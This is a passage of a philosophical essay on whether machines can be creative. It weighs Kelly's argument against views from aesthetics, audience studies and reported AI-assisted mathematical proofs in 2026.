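- **Work without evaluation**, such as that of chimpanzees who go on adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away.

Kelly's monkey falls under the first. His "algorithmic formalism" seems to run the second and third together, and Gaut gives the reason Kelly leaves out, that such processes involve no understanding. Gaut relies on John Searle's Chinese room to show that computers have no understanding. In this thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. *What is Creativity?* (Hertzmann, 2023) adapts the thought experiment to poetry. An employee who knows no Spanish produces a much-admired Spanish poem by following very detailed instructions, which may include rolling dice. Hertzmann expects most people to agree that the employee is not creative, and argues that computers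 work in exactly this way.

The employee is only one part of the system, though the intuition about him is hard to resist. Critics of Searle have long answered that the understanding might belong to the whole system. Someone or something put a great deal of knowledge of Spanish verse into the instructions, and in a trained network, no person wrote them.

Helliwell (2026) uses that difference in *Can AI Create with flair?*, a paper in the *British Journal of Aesthetics*. Programmers fix the network's arithmetic, but the network learns its way of making pictures from examples, so painting by numbers is a poor comparison. As an example of evaluation, she cites generative adversarial networks, the kind of system behind *Edmond de Belamy*. One network makes images, a second scores how plausibly each could belong to the training set, and the first adjusts to the scores. Gaut sometimes asks for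 understanding *or* skill, so Helliwell argues that skill is enough and does not try to prove that such a system understands anything. People can be skilled without being able to explain what they do. A great actor may be unable to explain acting, and great players often make poor coaches. Gaut describes a skill as a learned accomplishment that not everyone shares and that improves with practice, and Helliwell thinks some AI systems have skills in this sense.

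Helliwell's examples do not quite show that skill can exist without any understanding. The actor who cannot explain her craft usually understands jealousy and grief very well. The adversarial network's second network rewards resemblance to existing pictures, which is the kind of pre-existing standard that Kelly says machines cannot escape. This limitation matters more for Kelly's argument than for Gaut's. Helliwell thinks current AI can act with a purpose but denies that it is an agent, and she does not say that flair alone would make it creative.

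In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) examines the long-standing objection that computers cannot be creative because they are strictly bound by rules. She rejects the simple version because traditional artists have worked creatively under strict rules. She argues that such work requires agency, and that the rules of generative AI only model some functions of an agent without making the system one. This supports Kelly's side with a better argument than his own, but it gives up the idea that rules disqualify a machine. It also raises again the question of whether a model of an agent is like a simulated waterfall, which is not wet, or like a simulated calculator, which does add. Answering that question requires an account of agency, and the fact that the model is a computation does not provide one.

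### Intention, stakes and choices

In *There's no such thing as AI art*, Matravers argues that AI lacks the intention that art requires. He accepts that a machine may make beautiful things, and he expects moderately expert judges to rate imitations of Agatha Christie, Vivaldi and Titian no lower than the originals. But he argues that art also connects us to another mind that meant something by what it made, and that an AI, unlike a human artist, has nothing at stake in each decision.

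This fits Schoenberg, who risked his reputation every time he conducted, and it explains why even superb machine music might leave a listener feeling that nobody had said anything. As a defence of Kelly, though, it requires too much, since he does not demand conscious intention. Linson replies by drawing on the critic Roland Barthes, who denied that an author's intentions fix what a work means. Readers can find things in a novel about its period that the novelist never intended, but they still assume that the novelist lived through that period. The reply therefore weakens the demand for intention but not the demand that an artist have lived a life.

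The most widely discussed recent case comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose *New Yorker* essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) combines two arguments. The first, which Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, is that art results from making a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the other 9,900.

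This count measures what the prompter contributes. It can show that a lazy prompter is not much of an artist, but not that the program's choices don't count. In *What Ted Chiang's New Yorker Essay Gets Wrong About Art and AI*, Jesse Damiani, a curator of exhibitions of art made with AI, objected that basketball and cooking involve many choices too. Marcel Duchamp, who exhibited a urinal as art, made his readymades by doing little more than choosing an object. A reader of *Can AI Make Art?*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, compared the prompter to a photographer who takes hundreds of pictures to get one. These are good defenses of artists who use AI, but Kelly can accept them because he already regards such programs as instruments.

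Chiang's second argument bears on the algorithm premise. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you" without being happy to see anyone, while a dog can communicate that it is happy to see you without any words. Chiang argues that a sentence becomes an utterance only through an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT is not using language because it feels and desires nothing. If that is right, anyone who hears its music as addressed to them is mistaken. Chiang's argument gives Kelly a reason why even a reliable and skilful process might express nothing, which his monkey example could not provide.

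The example favours Chiang, though, because happiness is a feeling, and many things that people communicate depend less on how they feel. A system that set out to explain a proof, noticed that its reader had misunderstood, and tried another way would be behaving as if it meant to get something across. For Dennett, that would settle whether it did. Chiang would answer that it still wanted nothing. They would then be disagreeing about what wanting is, and neither would need to mention algorithms, since the dog can communicate whatever the mechanism in its head turns out to be.

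Some of Chiang's critics accepted more of his conclusion than their titles suggest. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, argued in *The Atlantic* that AI art is real but not revolutionary, which would be consistent with Kelly's claim about radical creativity. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry but did not blame the nature of the technology. He found it mysterious that systems so capable elsewhere were making so little progress in art. Oliver's caution is also useful against Kelly, since bad poems by existing programs are not evidence about every possible program.

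### How much of the premise survives

Linson's two robots are the strongest objection to the premise as Kelly states it. The premise requires that just knowing an algorithm was at work settles how we may interpret the result. It doesn't settle this if one algorithmic system could have a history and a conscience while another shuffles notes. A defender could insist that no algorithmic system could have those things, but that again denies computationalism, and Thomson-Jones's artists show that strict rules alone are no reason to deny it.

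The other replies are easier for Kelly to answer. To respond to the possibility that brains are computers, Helliwell's case for skill and the story of Bob, he would need to say what human beings have that a machine must lack. But none of these replies shows that any machine has a vision. Kelly could answer with a narrower premise, that we cannot find a vision in the work of a system that has lived through nothing and wants nothing. Many people who reject his argument about algorithms would accept this premise, and it is close to the position he took in conversation in 2021. It would have to be tested against each new system, and it could be false of one of them.

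## Have communities accepted novelty made by machines?

The community acceptance that Kelly requires can mean at least three things. People may value a product without crediting the machine that made it. They may name the machine as the author. Or a field may change the standards by which it judges everyone's work, as Kelly thinks music did after Schoenberg. Communities have often accepted machines' work in the first sense and occasionally in the second. The third is hard to find outside Go, where AlphaGo changed which moves experts valued but not what counts as winning.

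### Who decides that a machine is an artist?

Nine months before Kelly's essay, Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe, argued in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) that art is an interaction between social agents. By social agents he means beings that we think deserve empathy and ethical consideration. He thinks people deny authorship to software for the same reason they don't give gifts to their coffeemakers. On this view, a child's drawing is art, and so is the latest of many near-identical landscapes that a painter sells to tourists. A computer therefore cannot become an artist just by making better pictures.

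Hertzmann imagines a program called the Intent Machine. It picks a news story and an attitude to it, pays online workers to turn the idea into images, and has other workers choose the best. A gallery names the program as the artist and explains exactly how it works. Hertzmann expects visitors to credit whoever built it, roughly as Kelly's premise about algorithms would suggest. But he thinks they would do so because they would find no social being inside the program, and he doesn't say that an algorithm could never be one. He would grant an AI authorship once we saw it as a social agent with something to say, and he doesn't think this would take human-level intelligence, since we have social relationships with pets.

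Hertzmann also worries that people could be fooled into reaching that point. Many users attributed feelings to Eliza, a 1960s program that matched simple patterns and repeated what they typed. He thinks it would be unethical to call such a program an artist, because people would then attribute to it emotions and moral weight that it lacks, and forget its designers. So Hertzmann agrees with Kelly that a community can be wrong to accept a machine, but he can at least identify the mistake as a false belief about what is going on inside the system.

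The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, also writing before Kelly, leaves less room for people to be wrong when they call a machine an artist. In *Can Machines Create Art?*, Coeckelbergh (2016) points out that if art is whatever people agree to call art, a machine needs only their agreement, and a robot dances if its audience says so. He finds this too simple, because the features of the work matter as well. He thinks artistic status emerges when people encounter a work, before anyone has a theory about it, and that human artists depend on the same unpredictable process. He expects our language to change as machines improve. He asks whether, if enough people came to speak of machine artists, we would have any objective basis for saying they were wrong.

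Communities are sometimes wrong about how they classify things. People called whales fish for centuries, and they were wrong because there was a fact about what whales are. Hertzmann and Kelly each think there is also a fact about what makes something an artist, and Coeckelbergh's question gives them a reason to say what that fact is.

Unlike these two, the AI researcher Ramya Srinivasan cites Kelly by name. In her introduction to a chapter on creativity in a 2021 report by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she approvingly cites his idea that creativity must find a place in society as well as being new. She also stresses "influence", meaning how far a work changes culture, people and policies, and what value it adds. She uses Kelly's premise about acceptance but not his premise about algorithms, and she looks forward to people and AI creating together.

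But influence is a poor test of who the artist is. In Hertzmann's history of photography, cheap realistic pictures drove painters away from realism, and he thinks the camera was probably one of the major catalysts of modern art. It did more to change the standards of painting than most painters did, but nobody calls it an artist, because people like Whistler and Munch worked out what painting should do next. Kelly could likewise say that any composer who takes up a machine's idea is the artist.

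### Prizes, streams and reviews

Image generators that work from a typed description became widely available in 2022. An image made with one of them took first place in digital art at the Colorado State Fair that year, which annoyed some artists. The photographer Boris Eldagsen won a Sony World Photography Award, then turned it down after revealing that he had made the picture with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Both prizes went to people, not to the programs. They show that a machine's product can satisfy judges by the standards they already hold, which Kelly had conceded when he allowed that experts might prefer a machine's chorales to Bach's.

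In music, the pop-rock project The Velvet Sundown, which describes itself as an "artistic provocation" about authorship in the age of AI, drew millions of streams on Spotify in 2025. Pons, Zukowski and colleagues (2025) mention it in *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 337 works by musicians who use AI. The researchers work for Stability AI, which makes generators, but their findings do little to promote the machine as a composer. AI generated whole songs for only a few of the 212 singles and 41 albums. Most of the musicians used it for parts of a composition or for sound design, and the researchers suggest that these musicians wanted to keep creative control. The survey left out casual users, who are more likely to let a program write the whole song.

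Some of these musicians use the machine's failings, such as synthetic voices and audible glitches, to make their music sound uncanny. Of the examples in the survey, this comes closest to a new standard, because listeners learn to enjoy what they would once have heard as errors. But the musicians chose to keep those errors, much as Whistler chose to paint haze.

Critics have been reluctant to credit the machine when they like the result. In *Spectrum of creative agencies in AI-based art*, Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman (2025) examined 39 newspaper reviews, contest reports and features published up to May 2023, and found seven ways of dividing the creative work. The first three treat AI as the artist's tool, as an assistant that deserves a little credit, or as an equal partner. The fourth puts the machine at the centre, as when a reviewer wrote that "the creativity bubbled out of the machine".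 In the fifth, the artist gives up all control, and one contest winner thought his images seemed "demonically inspired". The last two cover live improvisation, where no performer controls the outcome, and works whose human and technical sources the reviewer cannot separate.

Favourable reviews mostly credited the human artist, while unfavourable ones often blamed the AI. The sample is small and the pattern has exceptions, including warm praise for a "gracious and humble" robot. Still, if critics credit people for good work and blame machines for bad work, their failure to recognise a machine as an artist is weak evidence that no machine deserves that recognition.

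### What audiences say when they know

Prize juries' decisions and streaming figures reflect both the quality of a work and what people believe about its origin. Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, separated the two by asking about each directly. Their American participants read a short story in which either a person or an autonomous robot makes a painting, on purpose or by knocking over some paint. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the painting was art and that an artist had made it. The painting was abstract in the first experiment, which had 254 participants after exclusions, and a fairly realistic landscape in the second, which had 257.

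For the abstract painting, people were slightly more willing to call the human's work art than the robot's, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied). For the landscape, there was no significant difference. But in both experiments, people were far less willing to call the robot an artist than the human, by about 1.2 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the human's average rating as an artist would be higher than about 88% of the robot's ratings. Participants were also less inclined to say that the robot had wanted or intended to make a painting, which partly explains the gap.

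The 2022 results support Kelly's claim about the artist but not his claim about the art. His algorithm premise is about expressing a vision, and participants could call the painting art without thinking it expressed anything. *The Folk Concept of Art* (Mikalonytė and Kneer, 2023) suggests that people often do think of art this way. It tested 888 people on paintings and music, and found that neither intention, aesthetic value, nor recognition by institutions was necessary for something to count as art. However, participants in the 2022 experiments read about a landscape painting without seeing a picture, and a sentence of description is unlikely to move anyone.

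People who do see the pictures seem to look for a human maker. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked which ones a human had made and which they liked best. The median reader got 60% right, and the two most popular pictures were both by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. Readers thought a human had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The link between preferring a picture and thinking a human had made it was about as strong when the picture was by AI. Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI pictures.

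Chen and colleagues offer two main explanations. Believing that a person made a picture may increase people's pleasure in it, or people may treat their pleasure as evidence that a person made it. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but both are a problem for anyone who cites popularity in blind tests against Kelly. Someone who loves a machine-made picture because she thinks a person is speaking to her through it has not accepted a machine as an artist. She has made the mistake Hertzmann warned about, even though nobody tried to fool her.

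### From machine artists to prompters

Most public argument since 2022 has been about which people deserve credit and payment. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) examined 188 online articles and 19 companies' product descriptions, and found that most accounts came from journalists and technology companies rather than artists. They describe the idea as the creative part and making the work as a delay that automation removes. *Cosmopolitan* boasted that its 2022 AI-generated cover "only took 20 seconds to make". Artists objected that companies had trained the systems on copyrighted work, and that treating prompting as an art diminishes creativity. Chiang's argument about how few choices a prompter makes belongs to this later debate.

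The artist and researcher Dejan Grba comes closer to Kelly's question in *Art Notions in the Age of (Mis)anthropic AI* (2024). He describes the prompter as someone who sets the task and judges the results, while the program selects from averages of creative choices other people have made. He argues that imitating popular styles is not in itself artistic innovation and that image generators do not invent and develop new concepts. This resembles Kelly's remark about apprentices, but Grba bases it on how particular systems work and what people use them for, so a different system could prove him wrong.

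Ordinary people also seem to divide the credit among humans. *Laypeople's Egocentric Perceptions of Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) describes a competition in which some participants generated images and others judged them. Participants were most likely to assign authorship and copyright to the person who wrote the prompt and to the artists whose work had trained the model. In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026) showed 774 people in the UK identical paintings with different accounts of how the artist had made them. Participants gave the artist more credit for using a system trained on the artist's own past work than for using a standard one, but they did not find the painting more beautiful and were no more willing to count it as true art.

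Kelly's comparison with Miles Davis's trumpet describes this way of assigning credit well. That does not show the comparison is right, because people may stop asking whether the machine deserves credit when humans have money and copyright at stake.

### Two proofs and Kelly's dilemma

Kelly himself set a test for machines in mathematics, in the form of a dilemma. He argues that if mathematicians can understand a machine's proof, the machine has not massively surpassed them, and if they cannot understand it, it is not a proof. Two results that Anthropic announced in late 2026 come close to these cases, though neither was a reply to Kelly.

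The easier one to follow settles the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) described the five-page paper, signed by Claude, that Anthropic posted on 2 December. A linear operator moves the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every such operator keeps the points of some line through the origin on that line. The problem is whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of much of quantum mechanics. There, must every bounded operator map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space? According to the article, the paper constructs a counterexample, which proves that the answer is no. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's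 researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The question was decades old, and specialists can now read the answer in five pages. In his first case, Kelly treats their ability to read it as a sign that the machine is not far ahead of them. But an answer can be much harder to find than to check. Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8,051, while someone who starts from 8,051 and tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find a factor. Kelly's standard would also imply that Emmy Noether was not far ahead of other mathematicians because they could follow her proofs, and nobody concludes that.

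The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is closer to Kelly's second case. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the approach until, by his own account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

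A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need nearly 24 years to read 17 million lines. The certification came within a day, so it cannot have depended on a person reading every line. Mathematicians can instead check that the formal statement matches Riemann's conjecture and rely on Lean's core program, which accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules. This gives them excellent reason to believe that the hypothesis is true, but they may not learn why it is true.

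Kelly leaves out this third case because he treats having good reason to believe a theorem as the same thing as understanding its proof. He would probably answer that a checker's verdict is the single bit of information, yes or no, that he warned about. But mathematicians already rely on the human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, without having checked most of its roughly 15,000 pages. Kelly could reply that somebody once understood each part of that proof, whereas perhaps nobody has understood every part of the 17 million lines. That difference is real, but the theorem is still proved.

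Proofs can also become easier to understand. Michael Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician outside Anthropic, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his computer checks had confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. The later version is about 224 times shorter, and at the same pace it would take 26 working days to read. If someone turns it into an argument that experts can explain to each other, the proof will move from Kelly's second case to his first, even though the machine's original work will not have changed. Kelly can allow for this, since he accepts that recognition sometimes comes late, but then he cannot say that a proof nobody understands yet is no advance at all.

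Anthropic had a commercial reason to put Claude's name on the five-page paper, but Rubinstein, who works elsewhere, also named Claude alongside Alpöge in his title. Few of the art reviews gave a machine that much credit for good work. Both proofs answer questions that people had asked long before, so neither by itself changes what mathematicians consider important.

### What would count against the charge of denigration?

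Kelly can still answer that a community that accepts machines as creative has denigrated itself. But he needs a way to tell denigration from learning, because Schoenberg's opponents also thought that admiring him showed a decline in taste.

One sign would be that people ask less of a work than they used to, as when mathematicians lose interest in a theorem once a checker has approved its proof. The shorter, 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared after the Lean community had certified the first, which is mild evidence that this has not happened, though a shorter proof is not always clearer. Better evidence would be mathematicians drawing a new method from the machine's argument, teaching it to students and using it on problems the machine had never tried.

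In art, the evidence would have to come from people who knew that a machine had made the work. If they rejected most of what it produced, argued about what the best pieces meant, and came to judge human work differently because of those pieces, it would be hard to say that they had lowered their standards. Composers might also use the machine's techniques in film scores, as they did with Schoenberg's. The existing experiments cannot show any of this, because they record a single reaction to a picture or a short description.

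Kelly's argument would be stronger if audiences stopped caring whether anyone had meant anything by a work. The readers of Astral Codex Ten had not stopped caring, since most of those who loved an AI picture believed a person had made it.
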